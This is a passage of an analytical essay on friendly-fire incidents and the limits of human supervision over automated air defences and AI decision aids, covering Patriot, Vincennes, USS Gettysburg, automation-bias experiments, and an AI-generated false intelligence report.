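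It is also unclear what the batteries had detected. The CENTCOM summary does not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. In 2007 Hawley also described the incident as a misclassified aircraft, but in 2017 he attributed it to electromagnetic interference that had produced a track where there was no object. In this account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on the nearby F/A-18. If that is right, tighter criteria for identifying missiles might not have helped, and nor would a perfect transponder in White's aircraft, because the battery was not tracking his aircraft.

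### Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements

American Patriots engaged 11 objects in the war: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The friendly-fire rate was therefore 18 per cent, but this figure is rough because there were so few engagements. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) emphasised that Patriot had destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, but agreed that the missiles had caused no damage or loss of life. A CENTCOM spokesperson told Arms Control Today, for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that batteries let another six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot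 shot down about one coalition aircraft for every 20,000.

Both rates are correct. One in 20,000 is the risk that matters to a pilot taking off, while 18 per cent is closer to what matters to a crew about to fire. They differ so much because there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is a hostile missile, that the system detects 99 per cent of missiles and that it mistakes 0.5 per cent of all other tracks for missiles. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are missiles and the system raises the alarm for 99 of them. It also raises the alarm for 0.5 per cent of the other 99,900, or about 500. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

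99 / (99 + 499.5) ≈ 0.17.

About five alarms in six are false, even though the system classifies more than 99 per cent of all tracks correctly. People who hear "99 per cent detection" tend to assume that an alarm is 99 per cent certain, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. The proportion of real alarms depends heavily on how common missiles are:

| Hostile missiles among tracks | Real alarms per 100,000 tracks | False alarms per 100,000 tracks | Share of alarms that are real |
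|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 250 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 450 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 495 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 25 | 500 | 5% |

Detecting more missiles barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the system in the example caught every missile, that share would still be about 17 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, engineers would have to cut the misclassification rate from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 100,000.

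The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles in Iraq at 4,000 to 1, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Patriot clearly did much better than the imaginary system, or it would have shot down dozens of aircraft. But the number of sorties is only a rough substitute for the number of tracks. Many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several, and the board thought the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Crews also didn't fire at every alarm. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes crews seeing "spurious targets" labelled as incoming ballistic missiles on their screens, and some of these targets did not exist. Nobody has published a count of spurious targets, so the share of false alarms, as opposed to false engagements, is unknown.

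The same arithmetic shows why agreement between two batteries could be misleading. In the example, one alarm means a 17 per cent chance of a missile. If a second battery reports the same track and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to about 97.5 per cent, and firing may well be reasonable. If anything that causes a false alarm in the first battery also causes one in the second, the chance stays at 17 per cent. An operator who sees two missile icons can't tell which case applies. The errors that led to White's death do not seem to have been independent, since two radars running the same kind of software made the same mistake within seconds.

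Trusting the machine is sometimes reasonable. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot would need to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, when most fast tracks really are missiles and there is no time to discuss each one. But the Army kept operating it this way in a war that had thousands of friendly flights for each missile.

### What peacetime tests miss

A test range has a much higher proportion of targets, because testers want to see whether the weapon hits missiles. Suppose they fly 50 targets and 50 friendly aircraft past the imaginary system. There is a 78 per cent chance that it will not misclassify any of the friendly aircraft, in which case its crew will see only real alarms. The system's error rates are the same in both settings, but an alarm on the range is about 99.5 per cent likely to be real, compared with 17 per cent in the war.

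Tests also tend to leave out the coincidences that cause mistakes. The Tornado's transponder was dead, and the aircraft was descending towards a battery that had no data link. In a test, the aircraft's equipment is likely to work and the battery is likely to have all its radios. The interference Hawley describes is also less likely on a range with few other radars. Crews in a test may also know roughly what is coming. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

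Hawley's 2007 report found that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could. A few wrong labels on a test range can look like a minor defect without the base-rate calculation, which shows what they would mean in crowded airspace.

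### Hawley on training and trust

When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 gave the system a limited ability to stop ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was proud of the results, even though a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had failed to engage a missile that hit an American barracks. According to Hawley, success made the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' training and level of experience.

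In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that for 12 years officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied". An Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and criticised training by rote drills. Such drills could make a crew very fast without giving it any practice with cases in which the display misidentified a target.

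Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought this was a lot to ask of people. He put most of the blame on years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the operator's official role.

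Hawley says he warned of all this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that a senior member of the team that investigated the shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. It appeared in print only in 2005, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the original was. He also concedes that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often. His evidence makes a strong case that the Army should have trained its crews differently, but it can't show how many friendly aircraft a manually operated Patriot would have shot down or how many Iraqi missiles it would have missed. Hawley himself supports heavy automation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm human operators.

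After the shootdowns, the Army improved communications and software, taught crews to question the computer's labels and covered the incidents in training. But Hawley reported that crews still "shot down" friendly aircraft too often in a 2006 test of software intended to correct the faults. He wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes were still happening in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

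### USS Gettysburg

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, but human control does not always prevent friendly fire. A person aboard the American cruiser Gettysburg decided to fire when the ship shot down a friendly jet.

Early on 22 December 2024, Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming in to land on the carrier when Gettysburg fired a missile at each of them. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet accelerated, and the missile fired at it passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire. All the aircrew survived.

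The same inputs that had failed for the Patriot crews also failed on the Gettysburg. The ship's IFF equipment had been breaking down intermittently, and the people on watch did not know that it wasn't working that night. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours in the evening. The ship's radar coverage was reduced until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing, and the radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and somebody tagged the two jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

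Automation contributed to the misidentification. Aegis, the Navy's combat system, combines radar, IFF and data-link information into the picture the crew sees. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy traced part of the IFF problem to software and found the same fault on other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. People, not the computer, decided to fire, and the investigators held the captain responsible. They called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available. The Navy relieved him about a month later.

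The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human causes: too little training together, too little "forceful backup" from the captain's subordinates and poor cohesion in the group. Those causes were real, and Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. But the summary omits the failure of the ship's IFF, so someone who read nothing else might conclude that better teamwork would have been enough.

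### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, a phrase that suggests ground-based missile batteries. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to the debate about fully automated weapons.

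Later reporting pointed to a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single jet may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, which confirms that they were hit by friendly fire but not what caused it. If a Kuwaiti pilot chose the targets and fired, automation had no established part in the loss, and the incident should not count as evidence against automatic air defence.

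In the most recent case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The finding does not implicate an automated system, but it leaves open whether the other aircraft's radar or IFF misled its crew.

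## Human supervisors who cannot catch the machine's mistakes

Putting a person in charge of the machine is the usual remedy for mistakes like these, but it does not always prevent them. The Patriot batteries had operators in 2003, and the crew still fired on the Tornado. A supervisor makes an automated weapon more accurate only if she is more likely to reject its wrong answers than its right ones, which is hard to do.

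### What a supervisor has to add

Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. The supervisor rejects a share c of the wrong targets and a share r of the right ones. Among the attacks that go ahead, the share aimed at a wrong target is

10(1 − c) / [10(1 − c) + 90(1 − r)].

If c equals r, the share of attacks that are mistakes is always 10 per cent. A nervous supervisor who rejects three in ten targets at random will order fewer attacks, but each one is as likely to be a mistake as before. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the share of mistakes depends on the gap between c and r.

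| Supervisor | Wrong targets rejected (c) | Right targets rejected (r) | Share of attacks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Rejects at random | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Rechecks the machine's own display | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| Has a separate source and time to use it | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |

Supervisors often have too little time to catch a mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that several short-range air-defence systems, including the Goalkeeper gun and the Crotale missile, take about six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. In that time, a supervisor would have to notice the new track, judge it and press a button.

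She also sees the target mainly through the machine. If the computer has labelled a jet as a missile, rereading the label won't reveal the mistake, but a camera image might. Thales, which makes the Crotale, promotes its infrared camera by saying that radar shows only that something is flying, while a picture can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. The reasoning is sound, although it comes from a sales pitch, because the camera's errors have different causes from the radar's.

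Automation also changes an operator's work from doing a job to watching a machine do it. Like the Patriot crews that Hawley studied, operators go from boredom to overload with little in between, and they lose the practice that would help them recognise a wrong answer.

Finally, she may have good reason to go along with an alarm that she doubts. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, M the cost of holding fire against a real missile and F the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Firing is the better choice if

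pM > (1 − p)F, or M/F > (1 − p)/p.

With the 17 per cent chance from the Patriot example, firing makes sense only if M, the harm from ignoring a real missile, is at least about five times F, the harm from firing on a false alarm. An army might well put the ratio lower than that. The operator may put it higher, because the missile would land on her and an inquiry will be harder on someone who overruled a correct alarm than on someone who followed a false one. If M is ten times F for her, she will rationally choose to fire even though five alarms in six are false.

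### The Vincennes

After the attack on the Stark in 1987, the US Navy gave its commanders in the Persian Gulf revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), reports that the ship's captain, William Rogers, had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders.

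Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai during this fight, 27 minutes late. Civil and military aircraft both used the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Airbus was in the air for seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five of them after he learned of a possible threat, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

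The crew of the Vincennes made two mistakes about the aircraft. The first was identifying the airliner as an Iranian F-14. An operator using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment selected the airliner on his console and received a military code that Iranian F-14s used. But he had set the equipment to listen for replies from the area around the airfield, and this listening zone did not follow the selected aircraft unless someone moved it by hand. The reply most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. The ship also picked up the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of code, so the officer coordinating air defence accepted the F-14 label.

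He had a sailor look up the flight schedule. The sailor reported that no airliner was due, but he was reading in a dark room, the timetable involved two time zones, and the flight was late. Another officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Vincennes sent ten radio warnings and got no answer. Seven were on a military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none were on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using for much of the flight.

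The second mistake, the famous one, concerned the airliner's altitude. Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor whose job was to pass on such information reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. It was actually climbing, and the Aegis data showed this. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was above 13,000 feet when two missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board.

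Cox at least partly explains the reports that the airliner was descending, which the official inquiry could not explain. Vincennes had been tracking the airliner as number 4474, while a nearby frigate, Sides, was tracking it as 4131. The ships' computers, which exchanged tracks over a data link, kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending to land on a distant carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

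The Pentagon's first public statement gives this explanation some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described the airliner as diving at more than 500 miles an hour. A speed of 450 knots is 518 miles an hour, and the inquiry later put the airliner's speed at 400 to 475. But the sailor testified that he had reported a descent several times, and three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently. Confusion over one number may not account for all of these reports, and by then everyone in the room expected an attack.

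#### Whose mistake it was

Crowe's review of the inquiry found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. On this reading the mistake was human, and some analysts cite the Vincennes as a case of people trusting a machine too little.

That is hard to reconcile with the details. If Cox is right, Rogers asked the system about an aircraft and believed the answer, not knowing that the computer had given the aircraft's number to another one. The IFF operator also believed his equipment's reading, but his listening zone did not automatically follow the aircraft he was interrogating. Crowe himself recommended more work on the displays, and wanted the Navy to consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Navy later changed Aegis's displays after a seven-year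 research project. The system had the right data and the crew were trying to use it, but the failure lay in how the information passed between them, which a test of the radar alone would not have revealed.

David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, saw an aircraft that was climbing steadily and giving off none of an F-14's radar signals. It did not react when Sides pointed its missile radar at it. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. His ship was not in the gunfight, which must have made it easier to think. But he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he kept his conclusion to himself. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, except that Carlson was deferring to a machine on another ship.

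Crowe doubted that the altitude reports had decided the matter. Even without them and the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and kept heading for the ship, and Rogers was running out of time. This argument has some merit, since an attacker can climb too. But the climb helped persuade Carlson, and Crowe was also explaining why nobody deserved punishment. He wrote that nobody can "double check every piece of data" in the middle of a fight, which is a fair excuse for a captain but also a serious objection to any plan that relies on the captain to catch mistakes.

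### What Bode and Watts found

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international relations, studied what human control of air defences means in practice. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and looked closely at four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. The first two were Aegis and Patriot. The third, a Russian-made Buk launcher, destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. The fourth, an Iranian Tor-M1, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176.

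In both of these later cases the crews had very little information. The Buk launcher was probably working without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it. Commanders had warned the Tor-M1's crew that cruise missiles were on their way. The crew could not reach headquarters for permission and had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. They mean both that people can't deliberate at the speed of these systems and that each upgrade has left people a little less to decide. No government chose this outcome, which came about through decades of software updates, but Bode and Watts argue that it has set an unspoken standard for how small a person's role may be. Meanwhile, diplomats at the United Nations have been debating meaningful human control, the demand that people understand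 and can direct a weapon's use well enough to answer for it.

Since 1987, American law has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody has defined an affirmative decision. Hawley thinks an army can satisfy the rule with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

Bode and Watts think meaningful control requires three things besides the ability to stop an attack. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around her, and be able to question the machine's choice. The crew that fired on the Tornado arguably had none of these. Bode and Watts add that training alone is not enough, because even a well-trained crew has only a few seconds to decide.

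Bode and Watts have strong evidence for the lack of time but weaker evidence for a general loss of control, because they picked cases in which control had failed. Crews that correctly ignore false alarms rarely make the news, and nobody has counted them. It is also unclear how much automation contributed to the two later disasters. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. If so, frightened people made that mistake without a machine's suggestion. Bode and Watts also relied on public sources, including manufacturers' claims, and describe the catalogue as indicative rather than definite.

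### Experiments on automation bias

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment on how often people wrongly defer to a machine. Students did a simulated flight task, some with only gauges to watch and others with the same gauges and a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in roughly two cases out of three.

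These effects are large and cover two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as a gun crew failing to notice an unlabelled missile. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it, such as shooting down the Tornado.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the best-known experiment on a security task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

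People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also made a difference.

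This could worry an army, because a short course on a new AI tool might move soldiers from healthy distrust to the part of the curve where people are most gullible. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake. The experiment is better evidence of how the bias varies between people than of how often a trained crew would make a mistake in combat.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier research and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Horowitz and Kahn, because they measured knowledge of AI, which even an experienced pilot may lack, rather than skill at the task.

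Reports from the war in Gaza suggest how the bias could work in practice. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of Hamas, and that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputes +972's account. If it is accurate, those soldiers were an example of the supervisor in the first row of the table, and their review did not lower the machine's error rate.

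### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September that the report was wrong, in their CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

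The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake and could have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest data, but accepted the conclusion.

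Next, the analyst had AI write up the conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports. A reader might have thought to check an answer that looked like it came from a chatbot, but officers are used to relying on documents in this format. Any review the report went through before it circulated did not catch the error. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The Pentagon office that is supposed to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

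The officers who received the report also missed the mistake about the cargo, as did those who began planning the operation. Just before the operation, with armed troops getting ready to board and aircraft in the air, officials looked into the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the interception.

Keating calls the episode a seeming textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, although nobody has reported what checks the analyst made, but not the officers further along, who apparently didn't know a machine was involved. They trusted a colleague's report, as officers always have, and a warning about AI would not have helped them unless the report had been labelled as involving AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution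 and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

The officials who caught the mistake had two advantages over the crew of the Vincennes. A cargo ship is slow, so they had time to investigate. They also checked the report against the underlying intelligence instead of just rereading it. But it isn't publicly known what prompted them to check, so it is impossible to say whether a procedure worked or someone just happened to doubt the report.

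CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The claim that it was false matches what the officials discovered, though CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge would have been a grave incident, but grave incidents between states do not always lead to war.

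### The school in Minab

On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many people have since blamed AI, but the evidence so far supports a narrower claim.

The school was among about 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day with the help of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose and assign targets. Keating writes that outdated data in the system probably led to the strike, and cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

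Nobody has established publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target, that an AI model misclassified the building, or that a person approved the strike because the software recommended it. Palantir's upgrade doesn't settle this, because a company might be fixing a fault that caused the deaths or adding a check that would have been useful whatever caused them. Outdated data can also lead to deaths when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at an earlier address.

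The information reviewers use to check Maven's targets matters more than how fast they have to work, though speed is the part of the case against Maven that people find most persuasive. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Spending ten minutes on each of a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, which seven people working continuous shifts could cover in a day, and planners can check many targets before a war begins. But a reviewer who spent ten minutes comparing the school with the same outdated record that Maven held would have found that everything matched, whereas a recent photograph might have shown her that it was a school.

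## Weapons that keep acting after control is lost

To stop a machine that is making a mistake, a supervisor must observe what it is doing, understand what has gone wrong, decide what to do and have a command that works. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, because each command changes what the supervisor observes next. Failure at any one of these steps is enough to cause loss of control, which means that operators can no longer predict, limit or stop what the system does in time to prevent harm.

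In January 2017 the US Army lost contact with a Shadow reconnaissance drone during training in Arizona. The drone flew on for more than 600 miles, and the Army could not intervene because it did not know where the drone was. Soldiers searched for a wreck nearby, but nine days later someone found the drone in a tree in Colorado.

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 had plenty of information, including some 2,000 alarms, but could not make sense of it. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), they took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. On the Gettysburg, the missing step was a decision, the order to cease fire.

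### Harm before recovery

A rough measure of what a loss of control can cost is

harm before recovery = h × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) × n.

Here h is the harm that one system does per second, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the seconds people need to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the system. The last factor, n, is the number of systems that share the fault and are running when it appears.

Suppose an automatic gun fires ten rounds a second at the wrong target. If its crew needs two seconds to notice, three to decide and one to cut the power, the gun fires 60 rounds. Now suppose 40 guns run the same software, and an unusual radar echo triggers the fault in all of them at once. If one switch stops them all after the same six seconds, they fire 2,400 rounds. If one supervisor has to switch them off one at a time, at a second each, the first gun stops after six seconds and the last after 45, and together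 they fire 10,200 rounds. If each gun held only 250 rounds, the total would be 8,100, because half the guns would run out before she reached them. The number of deaths would depend on how many people were in the line of fire.

Scharre, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that autonomous weapons are more likely than people to repeat a mistake. A person who approves each attack may not prevent the first mistake but can refuse the next attack, whereas an autonomous weapon can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. A flaw in its software is also likely to exist in every other weapon of that type, while thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Scharre concluded that a fleet of autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if each weapon failed less often than a human-controlled one.

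Weapons that rarely fail can still be dangerous to rely on if they share a flaw. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in any month. If the errors are independent, as they might be with 1,000 different gunners, the army will see about ten a month and hardly ever more than 20. If a single shared flaw causes all the errors, all 1,000 weapons will fail together in one month out of 100, on average, and none will fail in the other 99. The average is ten errors a month in both cases, but an army that can plan for ten might not survive 1,000 at once. It would also get little warning, since there is a 70 per cent chance that the shared flaw would cause no errors in the first three years.

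Real armies fall somewhere between these two cases. The US Army had taught its Patriot crews the same drills and the same trust in the system, so their errors were hardly independent. A shared flaw has no effect until something triggers it, and guns in different places may not encounter the trigger at the same time. The F-22s' computers all failed because the aircraft crossed the date line together. But an enemy who discovers a flaw could deliberately trigger it everywhere, which is the best reason to take Scharre's argument seriously.

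### Torpedoes that came back

The measure assumes that people can stop the weapon. Submarine crews in the Second World War usually had no way to stop a torpedo after firing it.

On 25 October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship in the Formosa Strait. A gyroscope should have kept the torpedo on course, but the torpedo curved left and circled back. The captain, Richard O'Kane, saw this from the bridge, called for emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear. He reacted within seconds, but he could only move the submarine because he had no control over the torpedo after launch. It hit about 20 seconds after it was fired, and 78 of the 87 men aboard died. Another American submarine, Tullibee, had probably sunk the same way in March 1944, leaving one survivor.

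Those torpedoes were faulty, and neither was searching for a target. A homing torpedo can hit the submarine that fired it even when it works as designed. The German T5, which entered service in 1943, steered towards propeller noise, which its own submarine also made. German crews therefore had orders to dive to 60 metres or keep silent after firing one. Historians long blamed the T5 for the loss of two U-boats that vanished with everyone aboard, although later research attributed one of the losses to British depth charges. The evidence that homing torpedoes sank their own submarines is therefore weaker than the evidence that simpler torpedoes did. If it did happen, the cause was a gap in the specification, which made the torpedo steer towards propellers without distinguishing its own submarine's from those of other ships.

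Navies later fitted torpedoes with devices that shut them down if they turned too far from their original course. These devices work even if the crew notices nothing, which is important when the whole accident takes 20 seconds.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. By the next day, newspapers were describing something like an out-of-control robot. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells, emptying two 250-round magazines. According to the extract in lemonodor's *A Taste Of The Future* (2007), an officer tried to shut the gun down but could not because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Engadget's *Software glitch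 investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) added that the gun had been under fully automatic control.

Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account, reported in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, all in manual mode. In that mode, soldiers aim the gun and clamp the barrels so they cannot move sideways. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. The repaired gun then swung left, towards the other crews, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots.

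Lekota said that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, which can't be right. At 550 rounds a minute, the rate in the early newspaper story, a barrel fires about one shot in that time and needs roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. In both versions, the burst was far shorter than in the first reports and was probably over before anyone could have reached a switch.

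Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a military board of inquiry traced the cause to a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects the hand motor. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, the board and a separate police investigation both cleared the software.

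The inquiry also found no human negligence, but this finding is more open to question. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops had apparently not been in place. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said they would also have shut off its electrical and hydraulic systems. He was not part of the inquiry, but if he was right, a standard precaution would have saved the crews without anyone having to react.

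Lohatla is therefore not evidence that a computer attacked its operators. Within a week of the accident, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's called it "not a robot gone out of control" in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He suggested that a jammed shell had set off the ammunition, but that was not what the board found. The accident was still a loss of control, because the gun turned and fired when nobody wanted it to and the crew could not stop it in time.

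Ten of the 48 guns shared a fault unrelated to software, which also qualifies Scharre's argument. But an inspector can find a sheared pin by taking the gun apart, and pins are unlikely to break in ten guns at the same moment. Identical software can fail in every gun at once if they all receive the same input.

### Drones that lose their link

A drone that a pilot flies by radio needs a rule for what to do when the radio fails, and the rule has to work because nobody can correct it then. Typically the drone flies to a set point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and then goes home.

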